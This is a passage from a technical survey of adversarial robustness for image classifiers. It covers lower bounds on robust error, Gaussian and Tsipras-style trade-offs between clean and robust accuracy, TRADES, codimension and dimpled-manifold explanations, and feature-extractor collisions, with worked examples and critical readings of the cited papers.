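For fixed shifted classes, the best λ is now their sum instead of their maximum. Substituting this sum shows that, under a hard budget, the lowest cross-entropy equals the highest value to which the adversary can raise the conditional entropy of the label given the altered input. In the triangle, the adversary can make two labels equally likely given the altered input when only pairs conflict, and three when all three conflict jointly.

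A family of losses connects error with cross-entropy. For $\alpha\ge0$ and $\alpha\ne1$, the α-logarithmic loss of giving probability $t$ to the correct label is

$$\ell_\alpha(t)=\frac{1-t^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

At α = 0 this is $1-t$, the probability of an error, and as α approaches 1 it tends to $-\log t$. The table gives the lowest possible values under attack for the triangle.

| Loss | Only pairs conflict | All three conflict jointly |
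|---|---|---|
| Error, deterministic classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Error, soft classifier (α = 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| α = 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Cross-entropy (α → 1) | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The loss increases with α for every value of $t$ below 1, so a bound for a smaller α is also a valid, weaker bound for cross-entropy, which is useful when the cross-entropy program is hard to solve. García Trillos and García Trillos computed bounds for 50 images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, keeping groups of up to two or three inputs. With L-infinity distance and large budgets, their solver did not finish the cross-entropy problem within its iteration limit. In such cases, an intermediate value such as α = 0.75 can give a tighter bound than the error does. The solver also converged much faster when it started close to, but not exactly at, the solution for a smaller α. For α below 1, some of the optimal probabilities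 can be exactly zero, which would make the cross-entropy infinite at the starting point.

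## The case that robustness and accuracy conflict in the data itself

The optimal robust error alone doesn't determine how much accuracy on unaltered inputs a classifier must give up to reach it, and sometimes the classifier gives up none. The trade-off view is that on some distributions no classifier achieves both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error. Because this claim covers all classifiers, the conflict would remain with more data, better training, or even exact knowledge of the distribution.

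The earlier example, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 0.5, has this property, but it depends on placing a rare class between two halves of a common one. Bhagoji and colleagues exactly solved a less contrived case with two Gaussian classes.

### Splitting the difference between two Gaussian classes

Suppose two classes are equally common and have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Without an adversary, the best classifier errs with probability $Q(\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu})$, where $Q(t)=1-\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The square root is the distance from the midpoint between the means to either mean, measured in standard deviations.

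The adversary can use the attack described earlier, which shifts each class as a whole towards the other. Write $\mu=z+y$, where $z$ is a shift with $\|z\|\le\varepsilon$. Moving class 1 by $-z$ and class 2 by $z$ leaves means of $y$ and $-y$, so the classifier has only the remainder $y$ to work with. The best split makes that remainder as short as possible:

$$\alpha=\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}.$$

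After this shift, no classifier can have an error below $Q(\alpha)$, so $Q(\alpha)$ is a lower bound on the optimal robust error.

A linear classifier reaches the bound. Let it answer "class 1" when $w\cdot x>0$. For inputs of class 1, the score $w\cdot x$ is normal with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The adversary can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot z$ over shifts $z$ of length 1. The robust error is therefore

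$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Now take $w=\Sigma^{-1}y$, with $y$ the shortest remainder.

1. Both $w\cdot y$ and $w^\top\Sigma w$ equal $\alpha^2$.
2. The shift $z$ lowers the score by the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If another allowed shift lowered it further, moving $z$ slightly towards that shift would shorten the remainder, which is impossible.
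3. The numerator is therefore $\alpha^2$ and the whole fraction is α.

The robust error equals the lower bound, $Q(\alpha)$. No curved boundary can do better than this flat one, because after the adversary's best shift the classes are still Gaussians with a common covariance, and the best boundary between two such classes is flat.

### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

Let Σ be the identity matrix, so the coordinates are independent with variance 1. The first coordinate of μ is 1 and a hundred others are 0.1 each. The adversary has an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

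This adversary's best shift is $z_i=\min(\mu_i,\varepsilon)$, which moves each coordinate's mean as far toward 0 as ε allows. It reduces the strong coordinate's mean from 1 to 0.9 and the weak coordinates' means to 0. So α is 0.9 and the optimal robust error is $Q(0.9)$, or 18.4 percent. The classifier that achieves this error uses only the strong coordinate.

Together, the weak coordinates are exactly as informative as the strong one, and a classifier that used either source alone would have a clean error of 15.9 percent. Without an adversary, the best classifier weights every coordinate by its mean, which halves the clean error to 7.9 percent. The table shows the effect of lowering the weight on the weak coordinates while the strong coordinate's weight stays at 1.

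| Weight on each weak coordinate | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (lowest clean error) | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| 0.05 | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| 0 (lowest robust error) | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The conflict holds for all classifiers, not just linear ones. Any classifier with the lowest possible clean error, 7.9 percent, must agree with the one in the top row except on a set of inputs with zero probability, so its robust error is at least 26.2 percent. No classifier can have a robust error below 18.4 percent, and the other 7.8 points come from requiring the lowest clean error. Halving the weight on the weak coordinates removes two thirds of those 7.8 points and raises clean error by about one point.

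The first increase in the budget lowers α the most. Raising the budget from 0 to 0.1 lowers α from 1.41 to 0.90 because it reduces the signal in all 101 coordinates. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers α only to 0.80 because by then only the strong coordinate has any signal left.

### A mismatch between two geometries

The conflict disappears for the same data under an L2 adversary. A Gaussian with identity covariance and an L2 ball are both equally wide in every direction, so the best shift runs along μ. The remainder then also points along μ, and the best classifier is the same at every budget. With an L2 budget of 0.514, α is again 0.9 and the optimal robust error is again 18.4 percent, but the classifier that achieves it now has a clean error of 7.9 percent, the lowest possible for these data.

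Bhagoji and colleagues show that this happens whenever the adversary's ball has the same shape as the classes, that is, when the largest allowed shift is the same number of standard deviations in every direction. If the shapes differ, the adversary can remove more evidence per unit of budget in some directions than in others. As the budget grows, the best classifier then shifts weight away from those directions.

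An L2 adversary can also cause a conflict if the classes vary more in some directions than in others. For this adversary, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a short proof of the solution, which he credits to earlier work. If ε is less than the length of μ, the best weights are

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{with }\tau\ge0\text{ chosen so that }\tau\|w\|_2=\varepsilon.$$

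The formula splits the mean as $\mu=\Sigma w+\tau w$, and the adversary removes the part $\tau w$. With no adversary, $\tau$ is zero and the classifier divides each coordinate's mean by its variance. As the adversary's budget grows, $\tau$ acts like extra variance in every coordinate, which matters most for the coordinates that started with the smallest variance.

The effect appears with just two coordinates. Suppose one has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The small coordinate separates clean inputs better, since its mean is three standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes. The clean-optimal classifier gives it 15 times the weight of the large one and errs on 0.016 percent of clean inputs. But an L2 perturbation of size 0.3 can cancel the small coordinate's mean, and the classifier's robust error is 13.5 percent. The robust-optimal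 classifier gives the small coordinate less than twice the weight of the large one. This lowers the robust error to 2.9 percent but raises the clean error to 0.59 percent.

High dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a conflict, but it can make one much larger. If the L-infinity example had one weak coordinate instead of a hundred, the clean errors of the two best classifiers would be 15.7 and 15.9 percent, so there would be almost no trade-off.

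### Non-robust features

In this literature, a feature is any quantity computed from the input that helps predict the label. A non-robust feature helps on clean inputs but is useless or misleading once an adversary has changed the input. The weak coordinates above are non-robust features. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute them to the constraint people choose for the adversary, which need not match the geometry of the data. Under an L2 constraint, the same coordinates would be worth using at every budget below the length of μ.

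Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already given a starker example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ coordinates are independent and normal with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, each of these coordinates alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average predicts it with more than 99 percent accuracy.

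An L-infinity adversary with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can do more than erase the weak coordinates. It can move their means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that they point to the wrong class. The first coordinate, which is always +1 or −1, hardly moves. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is that any classifier with a clean error of at most δ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

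The bound follows from comparing two groups of inputs. Take an input of class +1 whose first coordinate is right. After the attack, its first coordinate is still +1, but its weak coordinates look like those of class −1. An unaltered input of class −1 whose first coordinate is wrong has the same distribution, so whenever the classifier gets the attacked input right, it would get the unaltered one wrong. Inputs with a correct first coordinate make up a share $p$ of the data and those with a wrong one only $1-p$, so each point of clean error allows at most $p/(1-p)$ points of robust accuracy. For inputs whose first coordinate is wrong before the attack, each point of clean error allows less robust accuracy.

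For $p=0.95$, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error, so a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent has at most 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95 percent of both, provided the budget is below 1, and by the bound no classifier can have higher robust accuracy. The optimal robust error is therefore 5 percent. Reducing the clean error below 5 percent raises the robust error above this optimum by at least 19 percentage points for each point of clean error removed.

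The concentration bounds, by contrast, allow more robustness as a classifier becomes more accurate. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that the two results are consistent, because the bounds they have in mind use the error-region definition, while Tsipras and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition.

With the numbers above, if a typical attacked input had occurred naturally, the odds would be about three million to one that it belonged to the opposite class. The accurate classifier therefore gives the most sensible answer by choosing that class, but the corrupted-instance definition counts this as an error. Under the error-region definition, with each input's most probable class as its true label, the clean-optimal classifier never fails, so neither this example nor the Gaussian one contains a conflict. The trade-off is real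 for anyone who needs to recover the original label, as a spam filter does when the sender has disguised a message. When the alteration has changed the input's most plausible class, the trade-off is less clearly a defect in the classifier.

### From the construction to trained networks

Ordinary training produces the fragile classifier in this example. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimizes a penalty for answers that are wrong or barely right. If η is at least $4/\sqrt d$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, minimizing the average penalty over the whole distribution gives more than 99 percent clean accuracy and less than 1 percent robust accuracy. Minimizing the penalty under attack makes both accuracies equal to $p$. The example also explains why attacks transfer between models, since every classifier trained on these data relies on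 the same weak coordinates and the same shift fools all of them.

They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

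With few training examples, adversarial training could improve a neural network's clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. With the full training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of the large ImageNet photograph collection, it lowered clean accuracy, and stronger adversaries lowered it more. This pattern fits a conflict in the data itself, because a loss caused by too few examples should shrink as the training set grows.

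But this does not prove that the conflict is in the data. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, and that networks might still get their accuracy from non-robust features. Robust training would then lower their accuracy without any conflict in the distribution. Nakkiran has replied to the trade-off argument along these lines, as have Morris, Murray and Stinson.

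### What TRADES does and does not prove

People often cite a second paper as proof of the trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=R_0(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The last term, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the adversary can push across its decision boundary. The identity holds for every classifier, because an input misclassified under attack was either misclassified already or classified correctly and then pushed across the boundary. The identity does not imply that reducing one term increases the other. For example, if the classes lie at 0 and 1 and the adversary has a budget of 0.4, a cut-off at 0.5 makes both terms zero.

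The paper does give an example of a real conflict. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but an adversary can move every input into a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that always gives the same answer has clean and robust error of 50 percent. The transport theorem implies that no classifier has lower robust error, since shifting one class by ε turns it into the other. The example depends on the classes touching everywhere, so it is weak evidence about data whose classes are well separated.

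The main theorems concern training. Let $s(x)$ be a score whose sign is the predicted label, with labels +1 and −1. Counting errors is computationally hard to optimize, so training uses a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss $\max\{1-t,0\}$, and minimizes its average $R_\varphi(s)=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s(X)Y)]$. For suitable losses and any λ > 0, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$R_\varepsilon(s)-R_0^*\le\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(s)-R_\varphi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(X)}\varphi\big(s(x')s(X)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

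Here $R_\varphi^*$ is the lowest possible surrogate loss, and ψ converts excess loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ is the identity. The last term penalizes scores that change sign, or nearly do, within an input's neighbourhood.

This is an upper bound on the robust error of a given classifier, so it can't serve as a lower bound. A companion theorem states that the bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are nearly equal for some distribution and some score. The theorem doesn't show that they are nearly equal for photographs, or that robustness and accuracy conflict in any particular dataset.

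The training method TRADES minimizes a version of the right-hand side, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, clean error rose from 8.7 to 18.3 percent and robust error under a gradient attack fell from 73.5 to 49.4 percent. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same change raised clean error only from 0.59 to 0.84 percent and cut robust error from 8.9 to 4.4 percent.

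They take these curves as verification of the theory. But the curves show the behaviour of one training method on one architecture, and their own comparison shows that such a curve can move. A larger network trained by the standard form of adversarial training had a clean error of 12.7 percent and a robust error of 53.0 percent. Training the same architecture with TRADES at $1/\lambda=1$ lowered these errors to 11.4 and 50.9 percent, so the first network had not reached any limit set by the data.

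On easy problems, robustness and accuracy may barely conflict. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks to tell ones from threes, the measured robust error at a budget of 0.1 was about 0.6 percent. Clean error can't exceed robust error, so a single network was close to perfect by both measures, unless a stronger attack would have found many more failures.

### The conflict with unlimited data

In the Gaussian setting, Kumano analysed in-context learning up to the limit of infinite data. Here a transformer receives labelled examples in its input and classifies a new input, the query, without changing its parameters. His theory covers linear transformers, which omit the usual softmax in their attention layers. Each task has two Gaussian classes with means of opposite sign and a common covariance, rotated at random, so the network must infer the relevant directions from the examples. The adversary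 can alter only the query, within an L2 budget smaller than the length of the mean.

If the network has enough layers and trains on attacked queries, its robust error on new tasks approaches the optimum as the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task both grow. In the limit its weights point exactly along $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, while the clean-optimal weights point along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The two directions coincide only if the budget is zero or if the classes have the same variance in all the principal directions in which their means differ. Otherwise, the network's clean error stays above the minimum by a fixed amount, however many tasks or examples there are. In the two-coordinate example above, that amount is 0.57 percentage points. Under the same conditions, the robust error of a network trained on clean queries also stays above its minimum by a fixed amount.

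Kumano also ran simulations in 100 dimensions, where the class means differed in ten directions with ten different variances and the L2 budget was 0.8. The table compares his measurements, from 1,000 training tasks with 1,000 examples each, with the values the formulas give for the two best classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible clean error, calculated | 0.7% | 95% |
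| Standard training, measured | 1.6% | 55% |
| Lowest possible robust error, calculated | 5.7% | 22% |
| Adversarial training, measured | 6.0% | 22% |

Adversarial training came close to its theoretical optimum, and its clean error had stopped improving, at 5.9 percent with 500 examples and 6.0 percent with 1,000. Standard training's clean error was about one point above the minimum, and its robust error was some 40 points below that of the exact clean optimum, although the robust error varied widely between runs. Near the clean optimum, then, giving up a fraction of a point of clean accuracy can greatly improve robustness.

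A shortage of examples is a separate obstacle to robustness. Kumano proves that when the length of the mean grows like $\sqrt d$ and the adversary can remove nearly all of it, a single example is enough to come within a fixed margin of the lowest clean error, but coming equally close to the lowest robust error takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$. More examples eventually remove this obstacle, but they don't reduce the conflict in the data itself.

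He also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes that were absent from the training data. The inputs were compressed versions of the images, and the adversary altered these instead of the pixels. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 percent. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 percent, and clean accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 74.6 percent. Nobody knows the optimal classifiers for these tasks, so we can't tell how much of either drop would remain with better training.

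## The case that vulnerability comes from how data sit in a larger space

According to the embedding view, classifiers are vulnerable because there are many directions in which an adversary can move an input off the thin surface where the data lie. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 coordinates, but photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, because most arrangements of pixels look like noise. The training data therefore carry no information about most directions.

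Each result in this section limits a training procedure, a trained network, a fixed set of features or a certification method. None of them changes the optimal robust error, which depends only on the data and the adversary.

### Codimension

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a surface of dimension $k$ in an input space of dimension $d$, so the surface has codimension $d - k$. The adversary can move any point on the surface by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. The tube has the full dimension $d$, and a classifier can be perfect on the surface but wrong in most of the tube. In the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, the codimension is 1 and the mistakes are on the spheres themselves.

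High codimension cannot by itself force a classifier to make errors. Let $r$ be half the distance between the classes. If $\varepsilon<r$, assigning each point to the nearest class correctly labels every point within $\varepsilon$ of the data, in any number of dimensions.

Trained networks behave differently. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, into spaces of growing dimension and drew 1,000 training points from each circle. Networks with ordinary training became steadily easier to fool as the dimension rose, although the distance between the circles stayed the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how many adversarial perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the share for randomly chosen directions, which follows from geometry alone.

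| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks clearly favour perpendicular directions. At codimension 500, even a random direction is almost always perpendicular, so the 93 percent figure is not evidence of a preference.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

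A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose that every point of each class surface has a training example of its class within a distance δ. An altered input lies within ε of its own surface, and so within $\varepsilon+\delta$ of a correctly labelled example. Every other class is at least $2r-\varepsilon$ away. The classifier is therefore right throughout the tube if

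$$\delta\le 2(r-\varepsilon).$$

The condition does not involve $d$, but the number of examples needed to achieve a given δ grows exponentially with $k$, so the guarantee is practical only for low-dimensional surfaces.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealized form of adversarial training, which guarantees the right label only within a distance $r$ of each training example. This training needs $\delta\le r-\varepsilon$, a sample twice as fine. For two flat, parallel patches with $r=1$, Pythagoras' theorem gives the exact requirements, which are $\delta\le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ for nearest neighbours and $\delta\le\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ for the idealized training. The number of examples scales as $\delta^{-k}$, so the idealized training needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many, which is more than 1,000 times when $k$ is 20. This comparison assumes that the idealized training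 misclassifies every point farther than $r$ from all the training examples. A real network also extrapolates, and a flat boundary halfway between the patches would be right everywhere.

Their other argument concerns volume. If training examples lie on a flat two-dimensional surface just densely enough for balls of radius ε around them to cover it, those balls fill at most about $\pi/d$ of the tube, the set of all points within ε of the surface. That is 3 percent in 100 dimensions and 0.1 percent in 3,072. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that training on such balls is a poor substitute for training on the tube.

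The shortfall arises because the balls and the tube have the same radius. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, where a ball of radius ε reaches only the points directly above its centre. Balls of radius 1.1ε cover the whole tube when δ is at most 0.46ε, whatever the codimension. If the classes are far enough apart, training against perturbations slightly larger than those the model must withstand removes the problem.

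In an experiment with two parallel squares a distance of 2 apart, networks were trained against an L2 adversary with a budget of 1, the most any classifier can withstand on these data. Attacks with smaller budgets still succeeded, and more easily in higher codimension. Even with 6,498 training examples, the network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. The design favours nearest neighbours, though, because both squares have their examples at the same grid positions, which puts the nearest-neighbour boundary exactly halfway between them.

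The evidence from MNIST is mixed. Adversarial examples computed against an adversarially trained network, with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, cut that network's accuracy to zero, while a nearest-neighbour classifier was still 78 percent accurate on them. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it but not the network. Some of the resulting images had begun to look like the wrong digit to people as well.

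### A conflict between norms

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also argue that no decision boundary can be optimally robust in every norm. Their example is again a pair of concentric spheres. When the radii are 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best L2 boundary is the sphere of radius 1.15, which stays an L2 distance of 0.15 from the inner sphere. According to their formula, the boundary equally far from both spheres in L-infinity distance comes within an L2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere.

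The example does not prove the claim, because the sphere of radius 1.15 is also optimal for L-infinity when robustness is measured, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measure it, by the smallest distance from the data to the boundary. The sphere's smallest L-infinity distance to the data is $0.15/\sqrt{500}$, which is half the L-infinity separation of the classes and the largest value any boundary can achieve.

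Robustness to L2 attacks can conflict with robustness to L-infinity attacks, as an example with two points in the plane shows. If class A is at (0, 0) and class B is at (1, 0.5), one classifier can withstand an L2 budget of 0.55 and another can withstand an L-infinity budget of 0.49. No classifier can withstand both, because the point (0.53, 0.05) is within L2 reach of A and within L-infinity reach of B. An adversary who may use either norm can therefore force an error of one half. Some researchers had blamed overfitting when a network trained against L-infinity attacks scored only 35 percent under L2 attacks. The example supports the reply that such a network may have learned exactly what it was trained to do.

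### Training on data in a flat subspace

Suppose the data lie in a flat subspace and the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the input by a matrix $W$. Gradient descent changes each row of $W$ by adding multiples of training inputs, so every change lies in the subspace. The part of $W$ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

Consider the simplest case, a linear classifier that takes the sign of a score $w\cdot x$. If the weights start as independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$, the perpendicular part of $w$ has a length of about $s\sqrt{d-k}$. An adversary who moves along it can reverse a score of size $m$ with an L2 perturbation of length

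$$\frac{m}{s\sqrt{d-k}}.$$

Quadrupling the codimension halves this length. Deleting the perpendicular part of $w$ would remove the vulnerability without changing any prediction on the data. Smaller initial weights also help, as does weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training.

The calculation applies only loosely to real image classifiers, because photographs lie on a curved surface that bends through nearly all the dimensions of the input space, and convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in the image.

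### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a model for curved data. In a simplified picture, photographs of two classes, red and blue, are scattered over a flat sheet halfway up a box. According to the model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet in a fast "clinging" phase, rather than forming the vertical walls between classes that one might expect. In a slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary then bends slightly below the red examples and slightly above the blue ones. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction.

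An adversary then needs only a short vertical step to cross the boundary. The step looks like noise because it is spread over many pixels and has little to do with the other class. On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples.

The model also accounts for a puzzling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They altered every training picture so that a network gave it another class's label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary test pictures well. In the model, the old boundary runs a distance ε below the reds. The altered reds sit 2ε below their old positions and carry the label "blue", so the new boundary has to pass ε above them, which is where the old boundary was.

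Two-layer networks trained on a line inside a square and on a plane inside a cube developed boundaries of this shape. For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They split each adversarial perturbation into parts along and perpendicular to the surface, and also ran attacks confined to the surface.

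The table compares their measurements with a simple baseline, which assumes that the score is locally linear and that its gradient points in a random direction, independent of the surface. For a $k$-dimensional surface in $n$-dimensional space, the part of the attack along the surface then contributes a share $k/n$ of its effect, and an attack confined to the surface must move $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far as an unrestricted one.

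| Dataset | Dimensions of surface and input | Effect from the part along the surface: baseline | Measured | Extra distance for a surface-only attack: baseline | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 2% | 8% | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4% | 4% | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 2% | 2% | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

The attacks work mainly off the surface, as Shamir and colleagues say. But a randomly oriented gradient would give much the same figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on MNIST the gradient is more aligned with the surface than a random one would be. The measurements therefore support the simpler argument that more directions lead off the surface than along it, but give little support to the model's more specific claim that networks develop especially steep slopes perpendicular to the data.

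The estimate of the surface is also rough. The average adversarial perturbation on CIFAR-10 had a length of about 0.30. The autoencoder's mean squared error implies that reconstructions differ from the original pictures by about 0.55, and the paper separately reports an average distance of 7.88. By either figure, the pictures lie farther from the supposed surface than from their adversarial examples.

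Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object to explanations of this kind because researchers have also found adversarial examples on the data surface. Classifiers can also be vulnerable when the data don't lie on a thin surface. The Gaussian data of Tsipras and colleagues fill every dimension, and ordinary training on them still produces a fragile classifier. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why one perturbation often fools several different networks.

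### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli look at the inputs a network accepts instead of the surface on which the data lie. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample it as follows:

1. Start from a picture whose pixel values are random and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, and clip any value that leaves the range.
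3. Repeat until the probability passes 0.9, and keep the picture.

From up to a million such pictures they compute the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions of the sample. If the pictures vary equally in $m$ directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is $m$.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8 percent clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a single class. An alternative estimate based on distances between neighbouring samples gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the pictures. On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard network exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, produced equally high values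 for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish.

Salvatore and colleagues infer that the network's "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, so that every image is close to it. The participation ratio alone can't establish this, because it ignores size, so a cube with sides of 0.01 scores as high as the whole space. The ratio also depends on the starting noise. A million unoptimized images of pure noise would score $3072/(1+3072/10^6)$, or about 3,063. The reported 3,060 therefore mostly reflects the starting noise and how little the search had to move from it.

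That short distance is the more informative finding because it means that an image the classifier confidently labels "cat" lies near almost any picture of noise. Metric concentration causes some of this closeness for any classifier. The cube inequality behind the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that even if a region holds only $10^{-100}$ of the cube's volume, half of all points in the cube lie within an L2 distance of 8.5 of it. For comparison, two random points are typically 22.6 apart.

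To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the class region as an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ with a random centre in a cube of dimension $D$. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With radii between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula gives only 11 in the second case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

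The ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with every radius equal to 1 would be at a squared distance of about 470. Even a squared distance of 50 is far beyond the usual attack on CIFAR-10, whose L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 length of at most about 3.

They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70 percent. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and in them the search had to travel farther from its starting noise. In the most robust networks, samples from a few low-dimensional classes were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer. But the relation is loose, and a network with 43 percent robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for its "frog" class.

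The correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. A network whose output changes little under small perturbations will, almost by definition, need larger changes to turn noise into an image it confidently classifies as a frog, and larger changes leave more of a common pattern in the samples. The probability cut-off of 0.9 also selects unusually extreme inputs for robust networks, because they typically give only 60 to 70 percent probability to test pictures they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95 percent or more. A better test would be to train networks to have a lower participation ratio and then measure their robust accuracy.

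Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that robustness is unattainable unless a network's classes become about as low-dimensional as natural ones. The two parallel squares are a counterexample. A classifier that splits the space at the plane halfway between them gives each class half of the space, although each class's data are two-dimensional. It withstands every L2 perturbation shorter than 1, and no classifier can do better.

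### Collisions between learned features

Many systems reuse the early layers of a trained network as a fixed feature extractor and train only what comes after. If the extractor discards a difference between two inputs, no later layer can restore it. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, turn this into a lower bound. For an extractor $f$, inputs $u$ and $v$ of different classes conflict if the adversary can alter them to $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$ with

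$$f(\tilde u)=f(\tilde v).$$

If two altered inputs have the same features, any layers after the extractor give them the same output, even if the inputs look nothing alike. With two classes, the conflict-graph methods described earlier compute the lowest loss that any later layers can reach.

Their example uses a feature extractor made of two ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. For $u=(1,4)$ and $v=(9,-5)$, an adversary with an L2 budget of 5 can move $u$ to $(4,0)$ and $v$ to $(4,-5)$, which both have the features $(4,0)$. Without the extractor, the adversary would need a budget of 6.02, half the distance between $u$ and $v$, to make the inputs coincide.

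For a linear layer, an L2 adversary needs a budget of half the length of the component of $v-u$ that the layer preserves. If two digits are 6 apart but the layer preserves only a component of length 2, the adversary needs a budget of 1 instead of 3.

The distance between features does not determine this budget. Suppose an extractor outputs only the direction of a point in the plane, as seen from the origin. Two points in the same direction, at distances 10 and 1, then have the same feature. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can change the direction of the far point by at most 3 degrees, but can change that of the near point by 30.

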